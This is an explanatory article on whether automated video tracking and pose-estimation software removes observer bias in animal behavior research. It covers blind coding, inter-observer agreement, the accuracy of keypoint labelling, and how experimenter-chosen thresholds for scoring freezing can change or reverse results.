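# Automated behavior tracking as a remedy for observer bias in animal research

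## The observer bias that automation was meant to remove

Automated behavior tracking uses cameras and software, instead of a human observer, to record what animals do. A neuroscientist might use it to measure how long a mouse grooms, or a farm-animal researcher to follow hens around a barn. It appeals to researchers largely because it saves labor, but they also adopted it in the hope of removing observer bias, which is systematic error that comes from the person recording the behavior, especially from what that person expects. Winder, Brignall and colleagues (2025), in *Known and Unknown Biases*, class this old problem among the biases that animal behavior researchers widely accept and have tested by experiment. Whether software can remove the bias depends on where it enters the scoring process, which is easiest to see when people score behavior by hand.

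### Scoring by hand

An observer starts from an ethogram, a written list of behaviors with a definition of each. These definitions range from exact to vague. In the horse ethogram of *Effects of pre-conditioning on behavior and physiology of horses* (2017), an animal paws when it lifts a hoof, reaches forward with it and then drags the toe quickly back along the ground. The mouse ethogram in *The Assessment of Post-Vasectomy Pain in Mice* (2012) defines "Groom" only as "Grooming", and a flinch as a small movement of the whole body, which leaves the observer to decide how small.

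With the list at hand, the scorer watches the animals live or on video, usually with a program that logs key presses. BORIS is a common one, according to *EthoCRED* (2024), a set of criteria for judging studies of how pollutants change behavior. One press can mark the start of a behavior and another its end. This produces a series of bouts, which are unbroken runs of video frames scored as one behavior. The published paper reports how many bouts there were, how long they lasted, and how soon after the start of the session they began. Small scoring decisions can change these numbers. If a mouse grooms for five seconds with a brief pause in the middle, a scorer who ignores the pause records one bout, while a scorer who counts it as a stop records two. Counting the pause doubles the number of grooming bouts but hardly changes the time spent grooming.

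The standard protection is blind coding, which means scoring behavior without knowing which group or treatment an animal belongs to. *Sexual behavior dysfunction and sickness behavior as an early warning indicators* (2026), on Japanese quail exposed to the insecticide imidacloprid, describes a thorough version. A researcher who took no part in the scoring gave the treatment groups random codes, two trained observers scored the behavior, and nobody broke the codes until the statistics were final. Before they began, the observers both scored 10 pilot videos and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). When their scores later differed by more than 5%, they watched the recording together and agreed on a score.

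Many studies do less than this. In *Sex-specific discrimination of familiar and unfamiliar mates in the Tokay gecko* (2024), the scoring was blind to the stimulus but not to the lizard's identity, so a second observer watched 80 of the 280 trials as a check. In the horse study, the scorer knew the treatments. A second person scored 20 randomly chosen videos, the results matched, and the paper concludes that the risk of bias was very low.

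### Expectation, disagreement and drift

Agreement between two observers does not rule out expectation bias, which is a different fault from disagreement. Expectation bias occurs when someone who thinks the treated animals will be calmer records them as calmer. Observers disagree when they apply the same ethogram to the same video and get different scores. A third fault is observer drift, in which one person's understanding of the definitions changes without that person noticing. *Intra- and Inter-Observer Reliability of Qualitative Behaviour Assessments of Housed Sheep* (2019) warns that the risk of drift grows with the time between scoring sessions.

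Disagreement between observers and drift in their scoring mostly add noise. They can look like a treatment effect if one observer scores all the treated animals and another all the controls, or if one group is scored a month after the other, but a researcher can prevent that by shuffling the videos. Expectation pushes scores toward the observer's hypothesis. Van Wilgenburg and Elgar (2013), in *Confirmation Bias in Studies of Nestmate Recognition*, cite psychological studies in which two-thirds of recording errors favored the hypothesis, whereas random errors should split about evenly. Collecting more data averages out random errors but doesn't remove this bias.

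Observers can disagree without favoring either group. *Influences of Double Versus Snaffle Bridles on Equine Behaviour at Dressage Competitions* (2025) compares horses ridden in a snaffle bridle (one bit) with horses ridden in a double bridle (two bits). A second observer, blind to the purpose of the comparison or at least to the first set of scores, rescored 10 of the horses and got significantly different results, mainly because they recorded more mouth opening. The difference between the observers did not vary significantly by bridle, so it gave no sign that the original scores favored either one. But with only 10 horses, this check could have missed a modest bias.

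Observers can agree with each other and still share a bias. For example, two scorers who both expect a treated horse to toss its head may give closely matching scores. Balph and Balph (1983), in *On the Psychology of Watching Birds*, a commentary addressed to ornithologists, point out that repeated tests by people who favor the same hypothesis are not independent.

### How an expectation gets into the data

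A researcher's expectation can reach the published result by changing the animal, by steering what the researcher watches, or by coloring the researcher's judgment of what happened. *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences* (Holman, Head and colleagues, 2015) gives examples of the first and last: a researcher who unintentionally gives the control animals more food, and an ornithologist who sees extra aggression in birds because they carry a testosterone implant. Automated scoring can do little about the feeding error, because the animals really do differ and even a perfect record of their behavior would include the difference. It mainly affects the choice of what to watch and the judgment of what happened.

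The distinction matters because each route needs its own remedy. Boyd (2026) makes the same argument about wildlife records in *Rethinking bias in biodiversity science*. He sorts biases by whether they arise in sampling or at a later stage such as measurement, because the stage determines which correction to apply.

The cleanest evidence of bias in judgment comes from a class of veterinary students. In *Observer bias in animal behaviour research*, Tuyttens, de Graaf and colleagues (2014) trained the students in three scoring methods and then showed them each recording twice, slightly altering it the second time so that the students would not recognize it. They gave the students true information about the animals with one showing and false information with the other. Because the behavior was identical, any consistent difference between the two sets of scores had to come from what the students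 believed.

The scores shifted in all three tasks. Students recorded a higher ratio of positive to negative interactions among pigs when they believed breeders had selected the pigs for high social breeding value. They scored cattle as panting harder when told the air had been 5 °C warmer than it really was. In qualitative behavior assessment, where an observer rates an animal's emotional state against a fixed list of terms, they saw more positive and fewer negative emotions in hens they believed came from an organic farm. The size of this last shift was related to each student's opinion of hen welfare on organic and conventional farms, as one would expect if the students' beliefs caused it.

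All of these methods rely on observers' impressions, but a 1963 experiment suggests that expectations can also bias counts. Cordaro and Ison, whose results Balph and Balph summarize, had observers record the movements of planaria, which are small flatworms. Observers led to expect active worms recorded an average of 18 moves and 49 turns in 100 trials, while those led to expect sluggish worms recorded 1 move and 10 turns.

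*An undergraduate classroom experiment illustrates an effect of observer bias* (Keaney, Jones and Mulder, 2024) reports a more recent counting experiment, in which the observers also chose which animals to watch. It was run at the University of Melbourne in three successive years. The day before a class, each student received an email with a 60-word introduction to a video of feeding pigeons. Half the emails, assigned at random, implied that the birds were close to starving, and the other half implied that they were overfed. The students did not know that there were two versions. They all watched the same 62-second video of about 200 pigeons on a patch of grass, then estimated what percentage of the flock was feeding. Each student then chose one pigeon, counted its pecks from the start of the video to the end, and did the same with a second pigeon. The analysis covers 162 counts from 81 students.

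The researchers found clear evidence of bias in the peck count, which they had considered objective, but not in the flock estimate, which they had considered subjective. Estimates of the share of birds feeding differed by only 0.52 percentage points between the two sets of emails, with a 95% credible interval (the range that holds the true difference with 95% probability, given the model) from −9.20 to 8.43. Grouping students by their stated expectations gave a difference of 4.75 points, again with an interval that included zero. Students who expected hungry birds recorded 11.44 pecks a minute, while those who expected satiated birds recorded 4.12 fewer, a drop of 36.9% with an interval (9.8% to 56%) that excluded zero.

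Both groups' counts were far too high. When the researchers counted pecks for 35 pigeons chosen at random from the video, the flock's average came to 1.32 pecks a minute. Most of the excess came from which birds the students had picked, because people told to watch a pigeon eat look for one that is eating. About a third of the random pigeons (12 of 35) never fed, but only 16 of the students' 162 counts were of a bird that never fed. Keaney and colleagues think it likely that expecting hunger strengthened this bias toward actively feeding birds, and that students did not much miscount the pecks once they had chosen a bird. They did not test that explanation. Testing it would require the redesign they recommend, in which a grid and a random number generator assign each student a bird.

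A larger caveat is that the effect on peck rates appeared only when the analysis sorted students by the expectation they stated, and 24 of the 81 stated the opposite of what their email implied. When students were sorted by the email they had received, those who read about overfed birds recorded 15.8% fewer pecks, with an interval running from a 41.8% decrease to a 22.6% increase. The researchers' explanation is that many students never read the email, which would dilute any effect it had. This is plausible, but the email was randomized and the stated expectation was not, so the 36.9% difference is a correlation. According to the paper, students were also asked about their expectations at the end, when they entered their data. The question was what the email had led them to expect, but a student who had skipped the email and just watched a bird peck rapidly might well have answered "hungry".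 The study of veterinary students is stronger evidence that expectation causes a shift in scores. The pigeon study instead shows how a measure that looks objective can have a large subjective part that its designers miss, in this case the students' choice of which bird to watch.

Tuyttens and colleagues grant that veterinary students may not represent practicing ethologists. Keaney's team argues that researchers have more reason to be biased than students, because their publications and funding may depend on the result, while a student gains nothing if the pigeons appear hungry.

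An opportunity for bias does not prove that bias occurred. Male Eurasian jays that have watched a partner eat her fill of one food adjust which food they share with her. In the original experiments, the people scoring the males' behavior knew what the female had eaten. In *Experimenter expectancy bias does not explain Eurasian jays' (Garrulus glandarius) performance*, Ostojić, Legg and colleagues examined whether the scorers' expectations explained the result and concluded that they did not.

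### How often researchers guard against it

Unblinded experiments in evolutionary biology report effects 27% larger in the expected direction than blind ones, according to Holman and colleagues. *Minimizing Observer Bias in Behavioral Studies* (Burghardt and colleagues, 2012) reviewed several hundred articles from the 1970, 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010 volumes of five leading animal behavior journals. Fewer than 10% reported blind scoring or a check of agreement between observers. In a journal of human infant research, where people code video in much the same way, the figure was over 80%.

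Freeberg, Benson and Burghardt (2024) repeated the exercise on the 2020 volumes in *Minimizing observer bias in animal behavior studies revisited*. They found that reporting had risen in all five journals, substantially in some, but that all five still lagged behind the journal *Infancy*. These counts cover only what articles report. Some teams surely score blind without mentioning it, and readers can't tell which.

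Tuyttens, Stadig and colleagues (2016), in *Opinion of applied ethologists on expectation bias*, surveyed delegates at a congress of applied ethology, 39 before a talk and workshop on the subject and 51 after. On a ten-point scale, the delegates rated susceptibility to bias at 8.19 when a researcher with strong expectations used subjective methods, and at 3.03 when a researcher with no expectations used objective ones. They rated preventing bias in their next study as highly important but much less feasible. They also believed that expectation had influenced their own results less than those of their peers. They placed recording behaviors from an ethogram among the least susceptible kinds of observation, an opinion that the flatworms and the pigeons give reason to doubt.

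Blind coding can be hard to arrange. It needs a second person to hide the codes, and sometimes the treatment is visible on the animal, so no code can hide it. Balph and Balph conceded in 1983 that it may be unreasonable to ask a graduate student to hire and train observers who know nothing about the project.

### The case for automation

The same commentary was early to suggest automation as an alternative. Balph and Balph wrote that automatically collected data are likely to be "relatively free" of this bias, and they grouped such data with data from observers who do not know the purpose of the experiment. On this view, automation serves the same purpose as using a blind observer.

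A tracking program applies the same criterion to every frame from the first video to the last, in treated and control groups alike, however much video there is. It has no stake in the hypothesis. Two laboratories that run the same version with the same settings on the same file should identify the same bouts of behavior. A tracker could in principle follow every bird in view instead of the two pigeons out of 200 that a student had to pick, although someone still has to decide where to point the camera.

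Automation is also meant to address the conditions usually said to encourage observer bias. Balph and Balph list four, and van Wilgenburg and Elgar give the same ones: a vaguely defined variable, a subject that is hard to perceive, a need for subjective assessment, and an observer with an interest in the outcome. Software has no interest in the outcome, and it cannot run on a vague definition, so somebody has to turn "small movement involving whole body" into something a computer can calculate.

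A consistent program makes the same decision each time, but that decision may be wrong. To check, researchers compare the program's output with ground truth, the labels they treat as correct when they train or test a scorer. In this field, those labels are usually the judgments of one or more people, which may themselves be biased.

Suppose a person has marked 100 frames of a 1,000-frame video as grooming. The software marks 120 frames, including 90 of the person's 100. Its precision, the share of its detections that match the ground truth, is 90 out of 120, or 75%. Its recall, the share of true instances that it detects, is 90 out of 100, or 90%. The other 30 detections count as false alarms, and the 10 grooming frames it did not mark count as misses.

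All of those figures assume the person's 100 frames are correct. If the person missed 20 frames of real grooming and the software detected them, those frames count among its 30 false alarms and lower its precision. If the person knew which mice had received the drug and was a little too quick to see grooming in them, a program that learned exactly the same bias would score 100% on both measures.

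## From video to coordinates: tracking and pose estimation

Most automated scorers first reduce each video frame to coordinates, which give the position of the animal or its body parts, and then work out behavior such as grooming from how those coordinates change. The software that Segalin, Williams and colleagues (2021) describe in *The Mouse Action Recognition System (MARS) software pipeline for automated analysis* scores social behavior in pairs of mice this way, partly because classifying behavior directly from images takes more labelled examples. People still make choices in producing the coordinates, but most of these choices concern the image rather than what the animal is doing.

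### Tracking the animal as one shape

The older method tracks the animal as a single moving shape. Researchers have used it for more than twenty years in EthoVision, a commercial program from the Dutch company Noldus Information Technology. The *EthoVision XT 19* manual, updated in July 2026, explains a basic version called static subtraction.

The user first gives EthoVision a reference image, a picture of the arena with no animal in it. EthoVision converts the video to shades of gray, from 0 for black to 255 for white, and subtracts the reference image from each frame, pixel by pixel. If a patch of white bedding has a value of 200 and a black mouse standing on it lowers the value to 40, the difference is 160. Where nothing has moved, the difference is zero, or a few units if there is camera noise or a faint shadow. The user sets a lower and an upper limit, and EthoVision counts the pixels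 whose difference falls between them as the animal.

Tracking software then joins neighboring animal pixels into a shape and finds the shape's center, which is the average position of all its pixels. Luxem, Sun and colleagues call this "center of mass" tracking in *Open-source tools for behavioral video analysis*. If the center is at (x₁, y₁) in one frame and (x₂, y₂) in the next, the animal has moved √((x₂ − x₁)² + (y₂ − y₁)²), and multiplying that distance by the number of frames per second gives its speed. A mouse whose center shifts 3 mm right and 4 mm up between frames has moved 5 mm, which at 30 frames per second is a speed of 15 cm per second.

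Small errors add up in this calculation. If the tracked center of a motionless mouse wobbles by half a millimeter from frame to frame, the software will record 9 meters of travel in ten minutes. Smoothing reduces the problem, but somebody has to choose how much to apply. MARS, for example, averages each measurement over three frames.

Before tracking software, an observer might have counted how often a mouse crossed lines drawn on the floor, or timed how long it paused before exploring. Software took over both tasks and also locates the animal at each moment. Dell (2014) points out that direct observation preserves no exact record of events, only the biologist's subjective account of them. With a stored video and path, a second researcher can repeat the measurement.

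A person still has to set up the program by eye. In EthoVision, the user specifies whether the animal is brighter than the background, darker, or both, then moves a slider until the animal "(or the part which is of interest)" shows up fully with as little noise as possible. The manual gives no number for this. The user plays back different parts of the video and judges whether the detection looks right.

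Tracking results can depend on how much of the animal the software detects. Brown (2008), in *Detecting, measuring and correcting errors in automated behavior analysis equipment*, compared trained observers with the automated equipment in his own laboratory. His observers counted a movement only when all four of the mouse's feet had crossed a line. The tracking system followed only the front half of the mouse, so it could count a mouse that leaned over a line and drew back, and its totals were too high. Observers' expectations could not bias the system's counts, but the system measured something other than the movement the observers had defined.

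A single center point also leaves out most of what a body does. A grooming mouse and a mouse sitting still can have the same center and speed. Some programs also find the head and tail, but Luxem and colleagues note that simple tracking can't follow separate body parts, such as a rat's head as it looks back and forth between two options. In their example, an animal may move differently toward a large reward than toward a small one, and a neuroscientist who records only when the animal arrives could conclude that a brain cell responds to reward when it actually responds to movement.

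### Tracking body parts

Pose estimation software finds an animal's keypoints, which are body parts such as the nose or the tail base, in each frame of a video without physical markers. Two widely used open-source packages are DeepLabCut, released in 2018, and SLEAP, described in 2022, which can follow several animals at once. Both use deep learning, in which a neural network learns a task from examples.

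A person first chooses which keypoints to track. If they leave out a paw, no later analysis can recover its movement. People then select a set of video frames and click on each keypoint in every frame. According to Bhola, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Does advancement in marker-less pose-estimation mean more quality research?*, DeepLabCut reached human-level accuracy with 50 to 200 hand-labelled frames. With so few frames, the selection matters. If none of them shows a mouse curled up to groom its belly, the network has to extrapolate that posture from frames of mice walking or standing.

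During training, the network receives a frame and produces a map for each keypoint, in which each pixel's value represents how likely the keypoint is to be there. In MARS's own pose estimator, the target map for the nose is blank except for a small bright spot, with a standard deviation of one pixel, where people marked the nose. Training adjusts the network until its maps resemble the targets. On a new video, the software takes the pixel with the highest value in each map as the keypoint's location.

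MARS returns a location and a confidence score for every keypoint in every frame, even when the body part is out of sight. Low-confidence locations are often less accurate, so researchers commonly choose a confidence cut-off, discard the points below it and fill the gaps by interpolation. If the nose was 100 mm from the wall in frame 10 and 112 mm from it in frame 14, and the points between are missing, a straight line gives 103, 106 and 109 mm. This is a safe guess over a tenth of a second. Over two seconds, the mouse could have turned away and back, and the straight line would miss the turn. Raising the cut-off removes more misplaced points but creates more of these long gaps.

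The extra detail from pose estimation can improve measurements of behavior. A 2020 study by Sturman and colleagues, cited by Luxem and colleagues, compared DeepLabCut with EthoVision XT 14 and a system of infrared beams on common tests of rodent behavior. A neural network that classified behavior from DeepLabCut's coordinates performed as well as human experts. It also detected a drug's effect that EthoVision had missed, on head dips, in which a mouse leans over the edge of a raised maze.

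Many laboratories still score by hand. Bhola and colleagues reviewed 67 papers from 2016 to early 2025 that used pose estimation on rats or mice. Only nine mainly addressed a biological or medical question, while the rest introduced tools or demonstrated methods. The reviewers screened only the thousand or so records that a machine-learning tool had ranked as most relevant, so they probably missed some ordinary experiments that used pose estimation without emphasizing it.

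Pretrained networks reduce the amount of labelling a laboratory has to do. MARS comes trained for the standard resident-intruder test, in which an unfamiliar mouse enters another mouse's home cage. A laboratory that uses the same setup needs no labels of its own. For a different setup, it can adjust the trained network with new examples. Segalin and colleagues did this with another collection of mouse videos, paying online workers 38 cents a frame to label 5,577 frames, or about $2,100. The improvement leveled off at around 1,500 frames, which would have cost $570. EthoVision now has a deep-learning option too, but according to Noldus' *EthoVision XT* product page, it is limited to rats and mice with fur of an even color and to hooded rats, which have a dark head and a pale body.

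A pretrained network still reflects the human choices that went into it. A laboratory that uses MARS as supplied adopts its developers' list of keypoints, their camera position and their labellers' judgment of where a mouse's neck begins.

### How closely people agree on a keypoint

Segalin and colleagues measured how much those labellers disagreed. They filmed pairs of mice from above and from the front, and took 15,000 frames from each view. About a third of the frames showed a mouse with a device on its head, such as an optical fiber or a miniature microscope. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, marked nine keypoints on each mouse in the top view and 13 in the front view. The workers received written instructions and illustrated examples, and had to estimate the position of any body part they couldn't see.

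Five workers labelled every frame, and the researchers used the median of the five clicks as ground truth, calculating it separately for the horizontal and vertical positions. They chose the median because it resists outliers. If four workers place the nose at 50 and the fifth clicks on 90 by mistake, the mean moves to 58 but the median stays at 50. In simulations with ordinary random noise, the mean was slightly more accurate. When the simulations included occasional clicks far from the target, the mean's average error was 20.6, against 1.12 for the median.

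The researchers compared each worker's click with the median of the other four workers' clicks. In the top view, 86.2% of clicks fell within 5 mm of that median, compared with only 52.3% in the front view. They think the gap exists because body parts are hidden much more often in the front view, so workers guessed more often. Five millimeters is a fairly generous margin for an animal whose body is less than 10 cm long.

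The trained network placed 92% of keypoints filmed from above and 67% of those filmed from the front within 5 mm of the consensus. Segalin and colleagues describe this as the upper limit of human accuracy and infer that the quality of the human labels now limits the network more than its design does.

The network learned from medians, which smooth out each worker's slips, so it is not surprising that it lands closer to the median than a single worker does. This does not show that it is better than people at finding a mouse's nose. The test frames were also a random sample from the same collection as the training frames, so the network had probably trained on other frames of the same mice. The median itself can also be wrong, because some workers mistook the top of the head-mounted microscope for the nose. A median of five labels stays close to the nose if one or two workers make this mistake,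 but if three do, the ground truth ends up on the microscope. The researchers looked for these cases by eye and corrected them by hand.

The reported accuracy also depends on how much error the researchers allow. Besides counting points within 5 mm, Segalin and colleagues used object keypoint similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match and falls toward 0 as the distance d between the predicted point and the ground truth grows. Its standard form is exp(−d² / 2k²σ²), where k reflects the size of the animal in the image and σ (sigma) reflects how much people disagree about where that body part is. When σ is larger, the same distance lowers the score less. In the top view, σ was 0.039 for the tip of the nose and 0.067 for the side of the body, which has no clear landmark to click on.

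The developers of SLEAP had used a fixed σ of 0.025 for every body part, so the MARS team also calculated its results that way. For the side of the body, this makes the allowance 2.7 times tighter than the σ measured from human labellers does. Average precision summarizes precision across all confidence cut-offs. At a similarity cut-off of 0.75, the same coordinates from the same network had an average precision of 0.957 with the measured σ values and 0.732 with the fixed one.

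### Choosing the camera angle

The MARS team used only the top view to classify behavior because the front-view coordinates were poor. This meant the classifier couldn't use the paws, which were keypoints only in the front view. The team had already dropped the middle and end of the tail because labellers disagreed too much about them. That left seven keypoints in the top view: the nose, both ears, the neck, both hips and the tail base.

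A person scoring the same mice would look at the paws. The team's written definition of mounting includes the resident grasping the intruder's sides with its forelimbs, which is easier to see from the front. The human scorers watched both views side by side, while the classifier had to recognize mounting from coordinates that left out the forelimbs. Adding measurements from the front camera improved the classifiers little, so omitting the paws may have mattered little for the three behaviors studied (attack, mounting and close investigation). It could matter much more for a behavior that consists mainly of paw movements.

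Luxem and colleagues recommend filming from below in an open arena, where much of the information comes from the feet, and say that a view from above can be useful in home cages and in chambers where animals press levers. They advise placing multiple cameras so that each keypoint is always visible to at least one.

### Why tracking fails in patterns

An observer who looks away may miss any kind of behavior, but tracking software tends to fail repeatedly under the same conditions, so its errors do not average out as more video comes in.

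Many tracking failures start with poor contrast. One of EthoVision's detection methods, gray scaling, looks for pixels in a fixed range of gray, and Noldus recommends it only when the animal differs from the background in every part of the arena. A black mouse is easy to find on white bedding, but the software can lose it in front of a black shelter. A hooded rat is harder to track because its pale body blends into a white floor and its dark head into a black one, so the manual suggests an intermediate gray. Noldus also warns that tracking can go wrong after an animal urinates or rearranges its bedding, because the background no longer matches the reference image.

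One remedy is to keep updating the reference image as the video runs, which EthoVision calls dynamic subtraction. A setting called the frame weight determines how quickly older images stop counting toward the reference, and at its maximum of 100 they do not count at all. According to Noldus, that maximum gives poor detection in most cases, because an animal that moves slowly or sits still often disappears from the detected image. The software in effect treats the animal as background. Mice freeze when frightened, so in a study of fear the tracking would fail during the behavior being studied. In the manual, Noldus advises running some trials and, if the tracking is unsatisfactory, raising or lowering the setting by 20% and trying again.

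Brown's tracking system recorded mice outside the apparatus, passing through its walls, or "flying" from one arm of a raised maze to another, which he attributed to misaligned equipment or lights. Shiny surfaces can also produce false images, especially metal ones in line with infrared lamps, so Luxem and colleagues suggest painting the metal trays under test chambers flat black.

Pose estimation handles a changing background better, but it is still vulnerable to occlusion, which occurs when a cable, cage furniture, another animal or the animal's own body hides part of the animal from the camera. MARS can often infer a hidden keypoint from the parts it can detect. In the front view, however, it sometimes swapped the left and right sides of a mouse, as did the human labellers.

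When two mice touch, a program based on background subtraction may detect them as one large shape. When they separate, it has to match each shape to the right mouse. If it swaps them, it assigns each mouse's coordinates to the other until the software or a person corrects the error. In a resident-intruder test, an attack by the resident would then be recorded as an attack by the intruder. Fighting, mating and sniffing all involve contact, so these swaps are most likely during the interactions that studies of social behavior need to measure.

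In *EthoVision color identification*, Spink, Buma and Tegelenbosch acknowledge that software cannot use size to tell apart animals of the same size. They propose marking each animal with a color, which lets the software track up to 16 in one arena. MARS as supplied requires one black mouse and one white one. When Segalin and colleagues compared mouse lines carrying mutations associated with autism, they therefore gave every resident a white intruder from the same strain, BALB/c, so the results describe how the residents treat only one kind of opponent. They chose this strain partly for tracking, though its relative submissiveness also suited the experiment.

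If any of these conditions is more common in treated animals than in controls, tracking errors can look like an effect of the treatment.

### Why a coordinate leaves less room for expectation

Someone marking the tip of a mouse's nose has little opportunity to favor a hypothesis, because another person can look at the same frame and measure the error in millimeters. The MARS workers saw single frames in random order, so they could not tell whether a mouse was chasing another or just standing near it. Even a labeler who hoped to find that a drug made mice aggressive would have to know which mice had received it and which way to shift the nose marker, over thousands of frames. If the task were to label behavior as "aggressive", the same labeler could bias the results just by applying the label more readily to treated mice in ambiguous cases. Ratings of how hard a cow is panting, like those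 in Tuyttens and colleagues' experiment, also have no fixed point to mark.

Observer bias can still affect coordinates. A researcher's expectations have more influence where the image is unclear, and the workers' disagreement over the front view shows how unclear it can be. Manual correction is probably the step most open to bias. Brown's manual corrections of mice that appeared to fly are easy to justify because mice can't fly. Deciding which of two tangled mice emerged on the left is harder. A researcher who knows that one of them is the treated animal, and expects it to be the attacker, could resolve doubtful cases to fit that expectation without noticing. The same researcher could also readjust the contrast when a treated animal's track looks wrong but accept a similar track from a control.

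There is more room for bias when someone labels the coordinates as a behavior. In *Measuring Behavior 96*, the closing remarks of a 1996 workshop on behavioral research methods, Spruijt drew attention to the words "approach" and "avoidance", which presume that the animal intends something. If the distance between two mice shrinks from 20 cm to 5 cm, the coordinates show that one of them moved closer, but not whether it was heading for the other mouse or for the water bottle behind it. Spruijt was concerned that a program that reports "approaches" already contains an assumption about intent, which is explicit to the person who designed it but may remain hidden from the person who uses it.

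## Thresholds and settings chosen by the experimenter

The simplest way to identify a behavior from tracked movement is to have the software record it whenever a measured quantity, such as speed or distance from an object, passes a threshold (a cut-off value) and stays past it for a minimum time. The software applies the same rule to every animal, but a person chooses the threshold and minimum time, and the published result can depend heavily on that choice.

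### How software scores freezing

Freezing, which means stopping all movement except breathing, is a good test case because its definition is unusually clear. In fear conditioning, a rat or mouse receives mild electric shocks in a chamber, often just after a tone. An animal that remembers the shocks tends to freeze when the researcher later returns it to the chamber or plays the tone again, so researchers use the percentage of time spent freezing to measure memory. Anagnostaras, Wood and colleagues (2010) note in *Automated Assessment of Pavlovian Conditioned Freezing and Shock Reactivity in Mice* that researchers have widely adopted the procedure for large genetic and drug screens.

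Amorim, Moulin and Amaral (2019), in *A Freely Available, Self-Calibrating Software for Automatic Measurement of Freezing Behavior*, examined 122 articles from 2013 that used fear conditioning in rodents. An automated system measured freezing in 69 of them (57%), people measured it in 42, and 11 did not specify a method. Nine of the 69 articles did not name the system they used.

Most video systems begin by calculating a motion index, a measure of how much the image has changed. The free program *ezTrack* (2019) counts the pixels whose shade of gray changes from one frame to the next. Some pixels flicker even when the box is empty, so the user first films an empty box, and the program suggests how much a pixel must change to be counted.

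The user then sets a threshold for the motion index, below which the animal counts as still. The threshold has to be high enough that breathing does not count as movement, but low enough that a small movement of the tail does. The user also sets a minimum duration so that brief pauses do not count as freezing. If the minimum is one second, a mouse's 0.4-second pause between steps does not count.

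Some programs also fill gaps, so that a flicker in the tracking does not split one long freeze into two. BehaviorDEPOT, a program that works from keypoints, does this with a sliding window. Gabriel, Zeidler and colleagues give its default rule for freezing in *BehaviorDEPOT is a simple, flexible tool for automated behavioral detection* (2022). A frame passes if the middle of the back is moving at less than 0.59 cm per second and the head is turning at less than 15 degrees per second. The program then counts the passing frames in a window around each frame and labels the frame as freezing if the count is high enough. Finally, it discards any bout shorter than 0.9 seconds.

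Gabriel and colleagues got the best results with a window as long as the shortest real bout and a required count of about a third of the window. At 50 frames per second, that could mean a window of 45 frames and a count of 15. With those settings, a mouse could move for 30 frames, or 0.6 seconds, in the middle of a long freeze and the program would still record one unbroken bout. A person scoring by hand makes the same decision about a pause in grooming, but the person who sets the window makes it once for all the videos.

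### How a threshold can reverse a result

An invented example shows how much the threshold can matter. Suppose software records the motion index of two animals once a second for ten seconds. Sorted from lowest to highest, the control animal's values are 2, 3, 9, 12, 15, 16, 17, 22, 25 and 30, and the treated animal's are 4, 6, 7, 8, 11, 19, 21, 24, 26 and 28. There is no minimum duration, to keep the arithmetic simple.

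| Values counted as freezing | Control animal | Treated animal | Apparent effect of treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | 20% | 10% | Less freezing |
| Below 10 | 30% | 40% | More freezing |
| Below 18 | 70% | 50% | Less freezing |

The direction of the difference reverses twice, although each animal's movements are the same in every row. The average motion index is nearly the same for the control (15.1) and the treated animal (15.4), but the movement is spread out differently. The control has four values between 10 and 18, while the treated animal has only one. These values should count as freezing if they come from heavy breathing, but not if they come from small turns of the head. The motion index alone cannot distinguish the two, so a person has to look at the video.

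If the treated animal had a larger share of low values than the control at every possible cut-off, changing the threshold would alter the size of the difference but not its direction. Reversals are a risk mainly when the groups differ in how they move as well as how much. The experimenter can also set a minimum duration for stillness. If the values in the example had occurred in the order listed, a two-second minimum would leave the control's 20% at the lowest threshold unchanged but reduce the treated animal's 10% to zero.

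### Fitting the settings to the chamber

VideoFreeze, a widely used commercial system, scores freezing when motion stays below a set threshold for a minimum duration. The manufacturer's manual, Med Associates' *USB Video Freeze* (2024), calls the system "entirely automated". Luyten, Schroyens and colleagues (2014), in *Parameter optimization for automated behavior assessment*, found that settings that worked in one chamber gave misleading scores in another.

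Researchers gave rats five shocks in chamber A, which had a standard grid floor and a black triangular insert. The next day they returned half the rats to A and put the other half in B, a similar chamber with a staggered grid and a curved white wall, where they expected less freezing. They set VideoFreeze's threshold at 50 and its minimum duration at 30 frames, or one second, values that another laboratory had reported as validated for rats. With these settings, the software measured significantly less freezing in B in each of three successive series of 16 rats.

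Two people also scored the third series with a stopwatch, without knowing the software's scores. They recorded an average of 49% freezing in chamber B and 66% in chamber A, a difference of 17 percentage points that was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). The software recorded 48% in chamber B and 74% in chamber A, a statistically significant difference of 26 points (p = 0.01).

With only eight rats per chamber, the human result is weak evidence that the chambers had no effect, and 17 points is still a large gap. But the software widened the gap in the direction the researchers predicted, without anyone's expectations affecting its scores. The observers' expectations are unlikely to explain the mismatch. The observers could see which chamber a rat was in, so if they believed that rats freeze more in A, they should have given higher scores there, closer to the software's.

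Correlation, a common check, would not have revealed the problem. The correlation between the software's scores and the human scores was 93% in chamber A and 99% in chamber B. Correlation mainly reflects whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so a program that added eight points to every rat's score would still correlate perfectly with a human scorer. Luyten and colleagues also sorted the scores into 20 bands of about five percentage points each and calculated Cohen's kappa, which was 0.71 in B but only 0.05 in A. An excess of eight points is enough to move a rat into a different band, which helps explain why kappa was so low in A despite the high correlation.

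The researchers suspected that the different inserts had affected the camera's white balance. They adjusted the image in A to match B and tested seven more rats, but agreement remained poor, with a kappa of 0.06.

Another remedy is to choose different settings for each chamber. Luyten and colleagues contacted seven research groups that had used VideoFreeze with rats in several kinds of chamber, and found no common practice. Motion thresholds ranged from 18 to 150, and minimum durations from 0.77 to 3 seconds. Some groups used the threshold of 18 that Anagnostaras and colleagues had validated for mice, although rats are larger and change more pixels when they breathe. One group used 50 or 100, depending on the chamber. Another usually chose a value between 100 and 150 to suit the chamber and the size and strain of the rats, and used it for every animal tested in that chamber that day.

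If a laboratory uses a threshold of 50 in one chamber and 100 in another, any difference in freezing between the chambers depends partly on how well the laboratory chose each threshold. Luyten and colleagues leave open whether using separate settings makes chambers more or less comparable. They see no problem with the conclusions of the seven groups' papers, because most did not compare chambers directly. The one that did counterbalanced the chambers, varying which animals got which chamber so that a scoring error in one chamber would not affect only one group.

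Later studies also define freezing in very different ways. *Auditory stimuli suppress contextual fear responses in safety learning* (2024) counts a mouse as freezing if its movement index stays below 40 for at least half a second. *Mild Deficits in Fear Learning* (2024) requires at least two seconds of stillness, so a one-second pause could count as freezing in the first study but not in the second. The second study also changed its threshold between sessions. The image had to change by less than 0.07% from frame to frame during fear training, and by less than 0.02% during extinction, when the mice heard the tone without a shock. Groups can still be compared fairly within a session, but differences in freezing between sessions would partly reflect the change of threshold.

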